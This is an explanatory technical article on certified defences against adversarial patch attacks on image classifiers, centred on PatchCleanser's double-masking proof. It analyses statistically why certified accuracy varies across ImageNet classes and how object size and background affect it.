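# Why certified robustness to adversarial patches differs between object classes

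## Patch attacks, double masking and accuracy counted by class

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "hamster" or "stop sign". An adversarial patch is a confined region of the picture whose pixels an attacker may set to any values to cause a wrong label. The attack dates from 2017 and needs no access to the computer that runs the classifier. An attacker can print a pattern and stick it on or near an object, so that every camera image of the object contains the patch. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of defences for self-driving cars, gives the example of stickers that made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

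Some defences come with a proof that, for a given picture, no patch up to a certain size can change the answer, wherever it sits and whatever it shows. Researchers usually report how often the proof succeeds as one percentage for a whole test set, which can hide large differences between classes. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certified 62.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object, against a patch covering 2% of the picture, but the figure for individual classes ranged from 4% to 100%. Any explanation of that range has to start with the proof, because it sets the conditions a picture must meet to be certified.

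### The attacker

A threat model is a description of what the attacker can do. In the usual threat model for patch attacks, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, and can set the pixels in one square region anywhere in the picture to any values, but cannot change anything outside it. The defender knows the square's maximum size but not its position or content.

In symbols, let $r$ be a grid of zeros and ones with the dimensions of the picture, zero inside the patch region and one elsewhere, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all allowed regions. The pictures that an attacker can make out of a clean picture $x$ are

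$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1-r) \odot x' \;:\; r \in \mathcal{R},\ x' \text{ any picture} \,\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Assuming that patches are square is only a mild restriction. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) observes that a guarantee against squares also covers any oddly shaped sticker that fits inside one, since an attacker who controls a square may alter only some of its pixels. The size limit is a more serious assumption, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is larger than the defender's estimate. A guarantee for one patch also fails to hold when the attacker uses two. Xiang and colleagues extended their defence to two patches, but with lower certified accuracy. On 500 random ImageNet images, it was 63.2% against one patch of 2% of the pixels and 45.8% against two patches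 of 1% each.

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Ideally, we would measure the share of images that the classifier gets right when the attacker uses the best possible patch. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, but Chiang and colleagues describe two ways to bound it. Running a particular attack and counting the images still classified correctly gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. Proving correctness image by image gives a lower bound called certified accuracy, which is the share of labelled test images for which a proof shows that the defended classifier answers correctly under every patch in the threat model.

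The upper bound can be very loose. Chiang and colleagues tested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that damps abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels on the assumption that patches contain many of them. ImageNet accuracy was 78% under a standard attack with a 42-pixel patch in the corner of the image, but fell to 14% when the attack accounted for the smoothing step.

Xiang and colleagues reported both bounds for PatchCleanser on 1,000 ImageNet images, using attack patches computed against the undefended network. The defended classifier kept 77.2% accuracy when the attack used 100 optimisation steps and one random patch location, and 69.9% when it used 200 steps and ten locations. Certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%, and no attack within the threat model can push accuracy below that.

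Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under an actual attack. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to a small, normally trained network for German traffic signs. The defended network reached 72.8% accuracy under their attack and 1.7% certified accuracy. The attack targeted the undefended network, so 72.8% is probably too high. But pictures that can't be certified may still withstand attacks, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Low certified accuracy for a single class likewise means that the proof fails on most of its pictures, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could actually break them.

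The check also needs the correct label, so it applies only to clean, labelled test images. Xiang and colleagues treat the resulting percentage as an estimate of robustness after deployment, not a guarantee for any individual picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing the unknown label with the classifier's own answer does not make the check work on successfully attacked pictures. If a clean picture passes the check and a patch then changes the base classifier's answer, the patched version can never pass, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which contradicts the new one. The paper's own method, which applies up to four masks at a time, can certify patched inputs, and did so for 35.1% of the successfully patched ImageNet pictures in its test with a 16-pixel patch.

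### Recovering the label or raising an alarm

The term "certified defence" covers two different guarantees, both of which *CrossCert* (2024) defines. Certified recovery means that every patched version of a certified image still receives the clean image's label. Certified detection means only that a harmful patch will raise an alarm, and does not guarantee the right label.

Detection is the weaker guarantee, and an attacker can exploit this by triggering the alarm constantly, leaving the system with no usable answer. But it is easier to certify. In Minority Reports, an early masking defence, the proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under each single mask. Recovery, as the next part explains, requires a correct label under each pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues ran both on ImageNet with the same network and the same masks. Detection reached a certified accuracy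 of up to 74.3%, though not at the same clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly). When both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified roughly 60%. So in that comparison, recovery gave up little certified accuracy and removed the alarms.

*PatchCensor* (2021) argues for detection over recovery partly because finding the correct label is difficult, and can be impossible, when the patch covers the region that identifies the object. No defence can restore the pixels that the patch has replaced. The surroundings sometimes indicate the label, such as open water around a hidden boat, but a class identified by one small region is at a disadvantage under any recovery method.

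### Double masking, step by step

PatchCleanser is a recovery defense that wraps around an ordinary image classifier, the base classifier, without changing it. It runs the base classifier on nearly the whole picture, with one or two squares blanked out, whereas older voting-based certificates count predictions from many small regions of the picture.

Double masking is meant to blank out the patch and classify what remains. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the defence uses a fixed set of square masks, each of which sets the pixels beneath it to zero. The masks must form a covering mask set, meaning that every allowed patch position lies wholly under at least one mask. At least one masked picture therefore contains no adversarial pixels, and the base classifier will usually label it correctly. The defender still has to identify that picture. An attacker who knows the masks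 can try to make all the other masked pictures yield the same wrong label, so with 36 masks a simple majority vote could go 35 to 1 for the wrong label.

Double masking deals with this in two rounds.

1. In the first round, the algorithm applies each mask on its own and records the base classifier's label. If all labels agree, the algorithm returns that label and stops. This is the exit by agreement, and most clean pictures leave here.
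2. If the labels differ, the most frequent one becomes the majority label. Every mask that produced some other label is a disagreeing mask. The algorithm takes the disagreeing masks in turn, keeps the mask in place, and adds every mask of the set on top of it. If all these two-mask predictions agree, it returns their label. This is the exit by confirmed disagreement. If they differ, it drops that mask and moves on to the next.
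3. If no disagreeing mask survives the second round, the algorithm returns the majority label. This is the default exit.

The masks added in the second round include the one already in place, and masking the same square twice changes nothing. So if the two-mask predictions all agree, they must agree on the label that the disagreeing mask gave by itself.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a picture of a dog and a patch that pushes the classifier towards "cat". Most masks leave the patch exposed, so "cat" becomes the majority label, but one mask yields "fox" and another yields "dog". The "fox" mask also leaves the patch exposed, so the label changes when one of the added masks covers it, and the algorithm discards "fox". The "dog" mask already covers the patch, so the added masks hide only ordinary parts of the photograph. The label stays "dog" throughout, and the algorithm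 returns it even though "cat" came up far more often.

Double masking adds a lot of computation, because in the worst case the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of masks. For their main network, a Vision Transformer (an architecture that divides the picture into small blocks and relates them to one another), Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per picture with the defence and 17 without. In *CertMask*, von der Brüggen, Chen and Guo claim to certify robustness with a single round of masking, using computation that grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

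### Why two-mask correctness is enough

Write $F$ for the base classifier, $\mathcal{M}$ for the covering mask set, $x$ for a clean picture and $y$ for its true label. Two-mask correctness is the condition

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The two masks may coincide, so the condition also requires a correct prediction under each mask alone. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for $x$, double masking returns $y$ for every picture in $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x)$.

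Let $x'$ be any patched version of the picture and $m^*$ a mask that covers the patch. Under $m^*$ the patched and clean pictures are identical, and they stay identical when a second mask is added. So $F(x' \odot m^* \odot m) = y$ for every mask $m$, and in particular $F(x' \odot m^*) = y$. The rest of the proof checks each exit.

*Agreement.* Suppose the algorithm stops because all one-mask labels are the same. One of them, the label from $m^*$, is $y$, so they are all $y$.

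*Confirmed disagreement.* Suppose the algorithm returns the label of a disagreeing mask $m_d$ because every two-mask prediction with $m_d$ agrees with that label. One of those predictions uses $m_d$ together with $m^*$, which covers the whole patch. The masked image then contains no adversarial pixels, so by two-mask correctness the prediction is $y$, and the returned label is $y$. This holds even if $m_d$ alone leaves the patch fully exposed.

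In the default case, the algorithm returns the majority label. Suppose this label is wrong. Then $m^*$, whose label is $y$, is one of the disagreeing masks. All two-mask predictions with $m^*$ equal $y$, so the algorithm would have returned $y$ before reaching the default case. This is a contradiction, so the majority label must be $y$.

The algorithm always leaves by one of these exits, so it always returns the true label. A clean labelled picture is certified if the base classifier is right under every pair of masks. Checking this requires trying every pair, but not running any attack.

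The converse of the theorem does not hold. A picture that fails at one pair of masks is not certified, but Xiang and colleagues mark it only as "possibly vulnerable". An attacker would still have to find a patch that exploits the failure. The theorem also implies that the defended classifier labels every certified picture correctly when there is no attack, since a patch that changes nothing is an allowed patch.

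### The size of the masks

How much of the picture the classifier has to do without depends on how large the masks are, and they are a good deal larger than the patch. Xiang and colleagues start from the width of the picture $n$, the width of the patch $p$ and the number of mask positions along each side $k$. The stride $s$, which is the distance between neighbouring masks, and the mask width $m$ are

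$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

In the standard ImageNet setting, the image is 224 pixels wide, the patch is 32 pixels wide, and the masks form a 6 by 6 grid. This gives $s = \lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and $m = 32 + 33 - 1 = 64$. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each side, where the last is shifted inward to end at the image's edge.

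The masks cover every patch position, which can be checked one direction at a time. Horizontally, a mask that starts at pixel 33 occupies pixels 33 to 96, so it covers any 32-pixel patch that starts between 33 and 65. A patch that starts at 66 extends one pixel past this mask, but the next mask starts at 66 and covers it. The six masks cover all 193 starting points in this way. The same argument applies vertically, so 36 masks cover all 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions of the patch.

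The patch covers 2% of the picture's area and each mask covers 8%, so two masks that do not overlap hide 16%. A guarantee against the patch therefore requires the classifier to classify the picture correctly with up to 16% of it hidden, wherever the two masks fall. The masks are larger than the patch so that fewer of them are needed. With one mask for every patch position, the masks could be as small as the patch, but there would be about 694 million pairs to check for each picture.

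With 36 masks there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases in which a mask meets itself. That makes 666 distinct predictions, the count that Saxena and colleagues also give for their traffic signs. (The order of the masks is irrelevant, so a loop over all 36 × 36 combinations would do nearly half its work twice.)

### What unanimity does to small differences

The certificate requires all 666 predictions to be correct, which can amplify small differences between classes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the base classifier errs on each mask pair with the same small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other pairs. The share of certified images is then $(1-\varepsilon)^{666}$.

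| Error per pair | Accuracy per pair | Share of pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.1% |

Under the unanimity rule, half the pictures in a class with 99.9% accuracy can be certified, but almost none in a class with 99%, even though both classes would look nearly perfect in an ordinary accuracy table.

PatchCleanser's overall results show that real classifiers do not fail independently across mask pairs. If they did, certifying 62.1% of pictures would require an error rate of about 0.07% per pair. The defended classifier would have to be 99.93% accurate on pictures with two pieces missing, yet it labels only 83.9% of unattacked pictures correctly. Failures must therefore be concentrated on the same pictures. A picture that the network cannot recognise at all may fail at hundreds of pairs but still counts as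 only one lost certificate. The mask grid also makes failures occur together. Most neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so if one hides the decisive part of an object, the next may well hide some of it too. Each mask also belongs to 36 of the 666 pairs, so if it causes an error by itself, most of those pairs will probably fail.

Without the assumption of independence, the error rates only bound the share of a class's pictures that lose the certificate. That share is at least the error rate of the worst pair and at most the sum of the error rates of all pairs. If every pair has an error rate of 0.1%, the share of pictures certified can be anywhere from 33%, when the errors all fall on different pictures, to 99.9%, when they all fall on the same ones. The table above therefore shows how much unanimity can magnify a difference between two classes, but not how much it usually does.

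The bound from the worst pair is more informative. If a mask at some position ruins most pictures of a class, most of that class can't be certified, however accurate the classifier is with masks elsewhere. Saxena and colleagues measured such a case on their traffic signs, with a 6 by 6 grid and masks of about the same relative size as on ImageNet. For the normally trained small network, a single mask at the border lowered accuracy by about 3%, while each of the four masks over the centre raised the error to between 50% and 59%. The worst of these four caps certified accuracy at 41% even before pairs are considered, and the remaining failures brought it down to 1.7%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in their test could be certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits covered.

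An experiment with the number of masks supports the same conclusion. In its fastest configuration, PatchCleanser uses 4 masks instead of 36, so it checks 10 pairs instead of 666. Although this leaves fewer conditions to meet, Xiang and colleagues report that certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.2% to 44.3%. By their formula, each of the four masks is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture, and two together hide more than half. What a mask hides evidently affects certified accuracy more than the number of masks does.

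### Counting by class

Certified accuracy for one class needs no new theory. Per-class certified accuracy is certified accuracy computed only over the test images of that class. It helps to split it into two factors. Let class $c$ have $n_c$ test images. Clean accuracy $C_c$ is the share of these that the defended classifier labels correctly without an attack. The certification rate $R_c$ is the share of those correctly labelled images that also have a certificate. Since every certified image is among the correctly labelled ones, by the corollary above, the per-class certified accuracy is exactly

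$$A_c = C_c \times R_c.$$

A network can have high clean accuracy and still have a low certification rate. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's Vision Transformer has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy, which imply a certification rate of 74%. The small traffic-sign network of Saxena and colleagues had a higher clean accuracy with the defence in place, 93.8%, but a certification rate of just under 2%. If a class has a certified accuracy of 30%, the network may rarely classify the object correctly even without a mask, or it may nearly always do so but often fail when part of the image is masked.

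Overall certified accuracy is the average of the class values, weighted by how often each class occurs in the test set of $n$ images:

$$A = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\, A_c.$$

On ImageNet, where the classes have equal numbers of test images, overall certified accuracy is a plain average over 1,000 classes. When the numbers are unequal, classes with more images count for more. Speed-limit signs made up 651 of the 2,000 images that Saxena and colleagues tested. None of those were certified, so the overall figure could not have exceeded about 67% even if every other sign had been certified.

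The average can hide large differences between classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, buses and keys, with 500 test images of each.

| | Test images | Correct without attack | Certified | Clean accuracy | Certification rate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 500 | 450 | 425 | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Keys | 500 | 450 | 175 | 90% | 39% | 35% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 90% | 67% | 60% |

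A classifier with 300 certified images in each class would have the same bottom row. The difference between classes doesn't show in clean accuracy either, which is 90% for both buses and keys. If the test set had held 900 buses and 100 keys, with the same performance on each class, overall certified accuracy would have been 80%, but a picture of a key would have been no safer.

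## How far certified accuracy varies across ImageNet classes

The 4% and 100% figures come from an appendix to the PatchCleanser paper, where Xiang and colleagues broke down their ImageNet result by object size and class. They used a Vision Transformer, the strongest of their three base classifiers, and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the picture. They had trained the network on pictures with two 128-pixel squares blanked out at random positions, so the results already include some benefit from this occlusion training. With the defence, the network's clean accuracy was 83.9%, about one percentage point lower than without it. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence, which had a clean accuracy of 54.6%.

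Xiang and colleagues name African hunting dog, hamster, rapeseed and yellow lady's slipper (an orchid) as classes with 100% certified accuracy, and Appenzeller (a Swiss dog breed) and screen as classes with 4%. Both groups include a dog, so the broad kind of object is a poor predictor of certified accuracy. They write that most classes have high certified accuracy, but give no median and no count of weak classes. That count can't be worked out from the overall average of 62.1% either, because the average would be the same if nearly 400 classes were at 4% and the others at 100%, or if only a handful were at 4% and the rest were in the middle of the range.

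Xiang and colleagues plot the classes in order of certified accuracy, along with the average object size for each class (the share of the picture inside the rectangles that annotators drew around the objects). Pictures with larger objects generally have higher certified accuracy, but they conclude from the plot that the class matters too. They left analyzing the classes with low certified accuracy to future work.

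### Later measurements

Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for ImageNet since, though there may be one in an appendix. Later papers on certified patch defences mostly report averages. For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report 53.4% for PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and 39.5% for their own method. Lyu, Lin and colleagues claim that CertMask gains up to 13.4% over PatchCleanser, measured over whole datasets. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), which proposes a better way to train the base classifier, gives an ImageNet average as its main result. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares certified detection methods by dataset and patch size. An average can rise by several points without any improvement in the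 weakest classes, so none of these results updates the 4% figure, which remains a historical measurement of one network.

The closest later result for a class comes from the traffic-sign test by Saxena and colleagues, in which none of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified. Their small network did badly on everything, with only about 34 of 2,000 test pictures certified. But if those 34 had been spread at random among the test pictures, the chance that none would be a speed-limit sign would be below 1 in 100,000, so the difference between speed-limit signs and the rest is real. Speed-limit signs make up several of the dataset's 43 classes, so this result is for a group of classes.

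### Could chance explain the spread?

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. The overall certified accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but the figure for a single class is much less precise because it is based on only 50 pictures. A certified accuracy of 4%, for example, means 2 pictures out of 50.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. The "true rate" here is the share that the defence would certify in an unlimited supply of similar pictures of the class. The simplest textbook formula breaks down at the extremes: for 2 out of 50 it gives a range that starts below zero, and for 50 out of 50 a range of no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ pictures it is

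$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Certified pictures out of 50 | Certified accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 31 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 50 | 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

The wide gap between the intervals for the strongest and weakest classes doesn't by itself show that classes truly differ, because with 1,000 classes some extreme scores will occur by chance. If every class had the same true rate of 62.1%, the number of certified pictures per class would average 31, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. The lowest of the 1,000 classes would typically have about 20 certified pictures and the highest about 42, so the published range would still have run from roughly 40% to 84%.

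The actual range is much wider than sampling error alone would produce. If a class had a true rate of 62.1%, its chance of scoring 50 out of 50 would be about 1 in 22 billion, and its chance of scoring 2 or lower would be smaller still. Using 99.995% confidence for each class widens the intervals enough that they very probably hold for all 1,000 classes at once. Even then, a class with 2 certified pictures has a true rate below about 31%, and a class with 50 has one above 75%.

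It does inflate any measure of the spread, however. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this for classifiers whose accuracy differs between groups of people, and the mathematics is the same for classes of object. They show that common summaries, including the gap between the best and the worst group, come out too large on average, because sampling error adds to whatever real differences exist. For the variance they derive the exact size of the excess. With $K$ groups, and a sampling variance of $\sigma_c^2$ in the measured rate of group $c$,

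$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{observed}}] = V_{\text{true}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \sigma_c^2.$$

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it. For certified accuracy on ImageNet, the estimate of $\sigma_c^2$ is $A_c(1-A_c)/50$. If the observed standard deviation across classes were 20 points, the correction would lower it only to 19, but it would lower an observed 10 points to 7.4. Xiang and colleagues don't give the standard deviation, but anyone with the full list of class results could compute it.

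Bootstrapping, which recomputes a statistic on many random resamples of the same data, is a common way to estimate an error range for the spread between classes, but resampling adds more sampling error to what the data already contain. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 observations each, with real differences between the groups. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value in only 15.4% of runs. Correcting for both kinds of sampling error raised this to 94.9%.

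The order of neighbouring classes in the plot is much less reliable than the overall spread. Each class has only 50 pictures, so the 1,000 classes share 51 possible scores and many must tie. Near the average, even two classes chosen in advance must differ by about 10 pictures, or 20 points, before the difference stands out from chance. A gap between 60% and 68% is therefore too small to interpret.

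The intervals reflect only the choice of images and don't cover differences between training runs. A second run might well change which classes have the lowest certified accuracy.

### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Appenzeller and screen appear in the paper because they scored so low, so their 4% is biased low as an estimate of their true rate. A class's score depends on both its true rate and which 50 pictures were chosen for it. The lowest-scoring of 1,000 classes are likely to have had bad luck with their pictures as well as a low true rate. If every class had a true rate of 62.1%, the worst would score about 40%, and it would probably score near 62% on new pictures.

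For the real ImageNet classes the exaggeration should be far smaller, since the true differences are large. Its size depends on how the true rates are distributed, which nobody has reported. Suppose that they follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $a$ and $b$. A class with $k$ certified pictures out of 50 then has an expected true rate of

$$\frac{k + a}{50 + a + b}.$$

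With a mean of 62.1% and a standard deviation of 25 points, $a$ is about 1.7 and $b$ is about 1.0. A class that scored 4% would then be expected to score about 7% on new pictures. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be expected to score about 13%. The same effect lowers expected scores at the top of the list, where a class that scored 100% would be expected to score 98% or 94%, respectively. So the weak classes are probably slightly better than their scores in the paper, but still very weak under either assumption.

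The standard remedy is to pick the worst classes on one set of pictures and measure them on another. Splitting the validation set leaves only 25 pictures per class to measure on, and a score of 1 out of 25 has a confidence interval from about 1% to 20%. ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures can't be used instead, because the network has learned from them and would probably score too well. A precise figure for one class therefore requires new labelled pictures.

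If researchers choose a class to repair because of its low score and then test the repaired network on new images, the score will tend to rise even if the repair did nothing. To measure the repair's effect, they need to test the original and repaired networks on the same new images.

### Clean accuracy, other networks and other patches

Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy for each class but not clean accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the weak classes have low clean accuracy or a low certification rate. If the network gets only 2 of the 50 Appenzeller pictures right without any mask, that class's low certified accuracy has little to do with patches. Classes with 100% certified accuracy must have both a clean accuracy and a certification rate of 100% on the test pictures.

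The overall figures suggest that both kinds of failure are common. Of all the pictures, 37.9% have no certificate: the defended network mislabels 16.1% even without an attack, and it labels the other 21.8% correctly but they fail the two-mask check. Ordinary errors account for about 42% of the missing certificates on ImageNet as a whole, but that share could be very different for the Appenzeller and screen classes.

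The class results also cover only one network and one patch size. For the other combinations, Xiang and colleagues give only overall figures, shown here as clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. ResNet is a convolutional network, which analyzes the picture using small filters that slide over it. ResMLP is a simpler design that mixes information between blocks of the picture.

| Base classifier | Patch of 1% | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% |
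|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 84.1% / 66.4% | 83.9% / 62.1% | 83.8% / 59.0% |
| ResNet | 81.7% / 58.4% | 81.6% / 53.0% | 81.4% / 50.0% |
| ResMLP | 79.6% / 58.4% | 79.4% / 53.8% | 79.3% / 50.7% |

ResNet and ResMLP have nearly the same average certified accuracy at every patch size, but they may well do best on different classes. The averages also don't show whether ResNet's nine-point deficit against the Vision Transformer at the 2% patch size is spread over all classes or concentrated in a few hundred. If the same classes had the lowest certified accuracy for all three networks, the images or labels would be the likely cause. If the lowest classes differed between networks, switching networks might be enough to improve some of them.

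The Vision Transformer's overall certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch, which covers 8% of the picture, and to 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter. Clean accuracy is still above 80% in the second case. Some classes that do well when the patch covers 2% of the picture must lose much of their certified accuracy with these larger patches, but there are no figures to identify them.

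The plot of class averages is also a weak test of whether class matters once object size is taken into account. Two classes could both have an average object size of 40% of the picture, one because every object fills 40% and the other because half fill 5% and half fill 75%. If certified accuracy drops steeply for the smallest objects and levels off for large ones, the second class will do worse, even if its objects are no harder to recognise at any given size.

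A regression that uses each picture's object size and class to predict whether it is certified would separate the two influences much better. Xiang and colleagues did not run one, though most of what it requires is public, including their code and ImageNet's bounding boxes. The computation is also manageable. Zhou and colleagues put the time to certify the whole validation set with PatchCleanser at 38 to 40 hours.

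## Object size

Object size is the only explanation that Xiang and colleagues tested image by image. They measured it as the share of an image's pixels inside at least one bounding box drawn by the annotators. Certified accuracy generally rose with size, which they had expected because a patch can cover a small object completely.

The reasoning from object size to weak classes has several steps:

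1. Every mask is at least as large as the patch, because some mask must cover the patch wherever it lies.
2. A small enough object therefore lies wholly under some mask or pair of masks.
3. With the object masked, only background remains, and the base classifier gets the label wrong.
4. One wrong prediction among the 666 costs the picture its certificate.
5. So classes whose objects are usually small have lower certified accuracy.

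The claims about mask size and about a single wrong prediction follow from how the defence works. Whether an object fits under a mask depends on geometry, but whether the classifier fails when it sees only the background has to be tested, and sometimes it still predicts correctly. The conclusion about classes also assumes that classes of small objects have no other advantage that offsets their size.

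### Which objects fit under the masks

In the standard ImageNet setting the picture is 224 pixels wide, the patch 32 and each mask 64. Any object that fits into a 32 by 32 square occupies a possible patch position, so some mask covers it wherever it lies. At the other extreme, a 64 by 64 object disappears under a single mask only if its edges line up exactly with the grid. For square objects between 37 and 64 pixels wide, the share of positions in which one mask hides the whole object is

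$$\left(\frac{6\,(65-w)}{225-w}\right)^2,$$

where $w$ is the object's width. Along each side there are $225-w$ places where the object can start, and each of the six mask positions hides it from $65-w$ of them.

| Width of a square object | Share of the picture | Positions in which one mask hides all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 100% |
| 40 pixels | 3.2% | 66% |
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 33% |
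| 56 pixels | 6.3% | 10% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The certificate also requires correct labels under pairs of masks, which hide more than single masks. Two neighbouring masks in a row cover a strip 97 pixels long and 64 high, so any object of up to 65 by 32 pixels, upright or lying flat, is completely hidden by some pair wherever it is. Two masks can't cover a square wider than 64 pixels, but they can come close. If a 64 by 64 object is in the centre of the picture, one pair hides 78% of it, which may well be enough to change the label.

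An attacker can completely cover an object no larger than the patch, so the masks are not the problem in that case. An object too large for the patch to cover may still fit under a mask, and it can then fail certification because the defence uses a few large masks instead of many small ones. A 12 by 12 grid would shrink the masks to 48 pixels but require 10,440 predictions per picture instead of 666. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy levels off as the number of masks grows, so the average gain would probably be small, though a few classes might gain a lot.

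Most ImageNet objects are much larger than this. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) computed the average object size for every class and found that objects typically fill about half the picture. Class averages range from 1.5% of the picture for swimming trunks to 85.6% for spider webs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Two masks cover at most 16% of the picture, so at least two-thirds of an object that fills half the picture always stays visible. PatchCleanser gives no certificate for 26% of the pictures it labels correctly, and it seems unlikely that most of these contain an object small enough for the masks to hide.

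### Recognising a picture from its background

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet pictures and filled the gaps with plausible background. Six networks still gave the right label for an average of 13.3% of the 1,137 resulting scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The best of 35 networks had the right label among its top five guesses for about 40% of scenes. About a quarter of the wrong first guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Such near misses don't help with double masking, which uses only the first guess.

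If the 13.3% figure also held for masked pictures, a class whose objects all fit under a mask could have a certified accuracy of at most about 13%. This is only a rough guide, because Bersch and colleagues removed objects of all sizes, and a small object leaves more background behind. Their filled-in scenes also look more natural than a picture with a black square in it, but PatchCleanser's network was trained on pictures with squares blanked out.

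Individual classes also differ from the average. Fatima and colleagues painted out the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures and measured a network's accuracy on each class. Snorkel, bobsled, gondola, geyser and yellow lady's slipper were among the classes it recognised best without the object. Yellow lady's slipper is the orchid that PatchCleanser certified on every test picture. The researchers also picked ten classes that the network rarely recognised from the background, nine of them dog breeds. Appenzeller, the dog with 4% certified accuracy, isn't among the ten. One class is weak evidence, but the orchid's result fits the idea that an informative background protects a class.

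Fatima and colleagues also found that networks recognise the background somewhat better in classes whose objects are small and off-centre, though they call the correlation rather weak. It still works against the size argument, because the classes whose objects are most likely to be hidden by a mask tend to be those where networks depend least on the object.

In an older experiment, *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40–50% accuracy on nine broad classes, against 11% by chance. Telling 1,000 narrow classes apart by background is much harder, as the 13.3% shows. So a classifier fails on most pictures once the object is gone, but for some classes it often still succeeds.

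### What a bounding box measures

An object's bounding box is a crude measure of how much of the object a mask can hide. A thin stick that runs diagonally across a box of 150 by 150 pixels counts as a fairly large object, because the box fills 45% of the picture. But two masks placed along the diagonal can cover about 85% of the stick's length, whereas they could cover at most 36% of a solid object that filled the same box. Flutes and fishing rods would therefore seem to have weak certified robustness for the size of their boxes, although the small area of the objects themselves is part of the reason.

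The number of objects also matters. Eight strawberries that each fill 4% of the picture cover 32% in total, the same as one large strawberry. Two masks may hide half of the large one, but if the eight are spread out, several will stay in full view. Xiang and colleagues used the combined area of all the boxes, which is better than counting the eight as one small object. The averages for swimming trunks and spider webs are per object, so they can't be compared directly with PatchCleanser's sizes.

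Position matters mainly for objects a little larger than the patch. A single mask can completely hide a square object in the exact centre of the picture only if the object is at most 36 pixels wide. A 48-pixel object there always stays partly visible, but a mask would hide it completely if the object moved so that its corner met the mask's corner. Classes differ in how well centred their objects are, so a comparison by size alone also includes some of the effect of position.

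A more serious problem is that size can have a different effect within a class than between classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports a correlation of only 0.14 between a class's average object size and the accuracy of the competition's classifiers on it, which suggests that size hardly matters for ordinary recognition. Fatima and colleagues found a large effect when they changed the size directly. They cut out each object with its bounding box, resized it and pasted it into the centre of its own background, with the original object painted out. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from its ordinary 76.1% to 65.9% when the pasted object was 112 pixels wide, 56.5% at 84 pixels and 38.6% at 56 pixels. The pasting itself must cause some of the loss, but it doesn't explain the steep fall from one size to the next.

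These results are compatible. Shrinking an object makes it harder to recognise, but classes whose objects are usually small may be easier for other reasons, such as appearing in distinctive places. Fatima and colleagues also pasted the 56-pixel objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, and accuracy dropped from 38.6% to 8.7%. The network therefore depends heavily on the background for objects of that size, even when they are in full view.

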